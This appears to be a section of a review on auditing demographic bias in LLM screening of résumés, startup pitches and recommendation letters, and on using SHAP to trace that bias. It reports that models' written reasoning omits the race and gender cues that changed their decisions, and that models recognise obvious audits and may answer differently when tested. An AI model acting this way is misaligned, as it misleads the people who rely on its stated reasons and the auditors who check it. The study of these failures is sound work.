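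In a plain prompt, four open-weight models (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B) had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any of the averaged results was 12 points.

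Other parts of the prompt also changed the effect. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

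The context changed the size of the gaps, but whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases in Meta's description about valuing people from all backgrounds, which seemed a likely cause, but the gaps stayed about as large.

The researchers also tested résumés without names, adding a line that listed the candidate as a member of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by at most 7.6 points. Race probably accounts for much of this gap, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race in a separate set of prompts. However, a college can also signal prestige or region.

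Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason for any decision. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Some of these decisions might have changed with any new name. But the model selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often in this scenario, so race and gender must have mattered in many of them. SHAP and counterfactual tests have an advantage here because they measure how the model's decisions change when the text changes, and don't rely on its stated reasons.

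Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in this study, and the size of a bias may differ in the newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening even reversed direction between generations of models.

### Job adverts, dates and hobbies

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates' qualifications the same and changed the job advert. They asked six small open-weight models, acting as recruiters, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Men scored slightly higher than women on average (6.85 against 6.72) when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Women scored higher, and by a wider margin (7.53 against 7.11), when adverts used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

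The shift was statistically significant for women but not for men, which does not by itself prove that the two shifts differ. The job titles also changed with the wording, but the pattern remained when the models saw only the descriptions.

For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The models rated the adverts in two roles, as recruiters and as job seekers of a stated race.

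| Role and race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, white candidate | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Recruiter, Black candidate | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Job seeker, white | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Job seeker, Black | 8.48 | 6.88 |

In the recruiter results, Black candidates scored slightly higher than white ones even with the "cultural fit" adverts. The wording therefore removed an advantage of 1.29 points, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the results as a penalty for candidates who are not white. The job-seeker results do reverse, with Black job seekers more interested than white ones in the inclusive jobs and less interested in the others. Part of this reversal may be reasonable, since a job that explicitly welcomes a group may suit its members better.

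In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) varied the context more widely. They asked models which of three options most people would consider typical: a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated. A sentence before each question set the country, the year, the style of conversation and whether the observer was similar to "you". Six of the 13 models answered 50 questions in all 360 combinations.

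Moving the year from 2030 back to 1990 made the models choose stereotypes 3 to 9 points more often, and the increase was statistically significant in four of the six models. Presenting the question as gossip instead of a direct statement added 3 to 7 points in five models. Making the observer dissimilar added 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 but almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing models in only one of these contexts could therefore be misleading.

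These shifts are weaker evidence of unfair treatment. If people in 1990 did hold more stereotypes, a model that chooses more stereotypes for 1990 may be answering correctly. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their questions may measure knowledge of stereotypes. They also tested the models on a few decisions. GPT-3.5 chose a job candidate with a background at Howard University and in diversity leadership 20 per cent of the time when the context was 2024 and 2 per cent when it was 1985. In a lending example, Claude Haiku always chose an applicant called Mueller for "California 1970" and always chose one called Patel for "Dearborn 2024". Both the place and the year changed, so we cannot tell which mattered. The researchers call these examples exploratory and do not present them as audits.

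A résumé can suggest a person's ethnicity and gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, while keeping the qualifications the same.

The models identified the groups easily, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The F1 score combines missed cases and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. Without the added details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130, and languages accounted for nearly all of the drop. Hobbies and activities mattered more for gender.

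A model that can identify a group doesn't necessarily use it in a decision. But when Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare or score the résumés, the results favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for an explanation sometimes increased the disparities. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning before answering removed a gap, and the remaining gaps favoured women. The two studies used different models, countries and clues, so they don't show which of these differences caused the disagreement.

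### Studies that found little dependence on industry

Hoffstedde and colleagues found a much steadier bias. They converted 60 American résumés to a Japanese format, gave each one 12 pairs of male and female names, and had five models rate the candidates from 1 to 10. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. Relative to how much this difference varied, the effect was 0.232 in finance and 0.192 in healthcare. It ranged from 0.171 for nurses to 0.264 for secretaries and favoured women in all four roles. Telling the models to ignore names and gender did not significantly reduce the bias.

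Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. Facchini used six pitches from different industries, which gave 36 combinations of model and pitch, and varied the founder's name and university within each. Founders from elite universities received more money in 35 of the 36 combinations, and women received clearly more than men in 35.

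The bias had the same direction across industries but not the same size, so Facchini's conclusion that it does not depend on industry is only partly right. For five of the six models, the advantage of an elite university was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for some pitches as for others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was close to zero for one pitch. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of this variation may come from changes in the models during the test. With the same pitch, the elite advantage for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks.

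Facchini's results also show that measuring only one output can mislead an auditor. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the difference in amount fell to about €9,000. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

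These two studies do not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because industry is only one kind of context. A model might treat women the same in finance and healthcare but change how it treats them when given a description of a company's culture or an instruction to be selective.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Their method did detect biases they had planted, so it could find an effect.

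The models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and the order of the candidates mattered as much as any demographic effect. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) likewise suggests that pairs of prompts identical except for the group may lead models to give the careful answers they learned in training. If so, the test is part of the context. SHAP might have the same problem, since it sends a model many incomplete versions of one prompt, but neither study examined this.

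### Gender cues in recommendation letters

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) used SHAP on text in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, though they did not study a hiring decision. They collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with placeholders and changed male words such as "he" and "father" to female ones, then trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender from the edited text.

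About 69 per cent of the letters were for men, so a model that always answered "male" would be right that often. The models' accuracy of 61 to 63 per cent is therefore uninformative. The macro F1 score is more useful because it gives both genders equal weight. Guessing at random in the right proportions would score about 0.50, and the best model, DistilBERT, scored 0.577, so it had found a real but weak signal.

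SHAP showed that "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed the models towards women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" towards men. Alexander and colleagues then masked the ten highest-scoring nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's score fell to 0.55. It fell slightly less, to 0.563, when they instead chose the words by TF-IDF, a measure of how distinctive each word is of one group's letters.

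This is evidence in SHAP's favour, because few people would have put "humanitarian" on a list of gendered words. But TF-IDF did better for RoBERTa, where masking the words it picked lowered the score from 0.553 to 0.53, while masking SHAP's lowered it only to 0.55. Masking either list made Llama 2 answer "male" almost every time. Alexander and colleagues also specified the attribute in advance, so SHAP found cues for a known attribute rather than an unknown bias. They had no data on who was selected, so they could not say whether the cues affected anyone's chances.

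When "impressed" was masked in the study, DistilBERT misclassified some letters it had previously classified correctly. Its prediction changed from female to male for 14 of these letters and from male to female for about 9. The word apparently counted towards different genders in different letters, which is a sign of context-dependence. Alexander and colleagues selected words by average SHAP score, which would miss a word whose effects cancelled out across letters.

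### Comparing attributions across prompts

The hiring and investment studies show that bias can vary with the surrounding text, but they did not calculate SHAP scores. Whether SHAP would have revealed the variation depends on how an auditor used it.

An attribution computed on one prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to a different one. With tabular data, SHAP substitutes values from background data that include applicants in many circumstances, but the methods described here run the model only on shortened versions of the same prompt. Removing "in 1990" from one of Basu and Chakraborty's questions shows how the model answers when no year is given, but not how it would answer for 2030. Similarly, the score for a candidate's name in a plain prompt doesn't show how adding text from Meta's careers page would change that score.

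Comparing attributions across prompts could reveal such a change. In the example at the start of this section, the name scored 0 without the company description and 10 with it, so an auditor who saw both scores would know that the description mattered. But swapping the name for a man's in each prompt would test the bias more directly. A quick version of Kernel SHAP did poorly on hate speech, which is a reason to check any token-level score this way.

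Attributions could add more when a long prompt produces a bias and nobody knows which passage is responsible. The auditor could make the gap itself the output:

$$v(S)=f(\text{woman},S)-f(\text{man},S)$$

Here S is the set of passages left in the prompt, and f is the probability of an interview. Suppose the gap is 0 with neither passage, 4 points with only the company description, 0 with only the instruction to be selective, and 12 points with both. The Shapley value is then 8 points for the description and 4 for the instruction. An interaction score would also show that 8 of the 12 points arise only when the two appear together.

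With ten passages, the Shapley calculation would take 2,048 runs before any repetition, because each of the 1,024 combinations of passages has to be run with both names. The auditor could use the same number of runs to swap the name in 1,024 different prompts. That would be better for finding out how often the bias occurs, while the Shapley calculation would help more in deciding which passage to rewrite.
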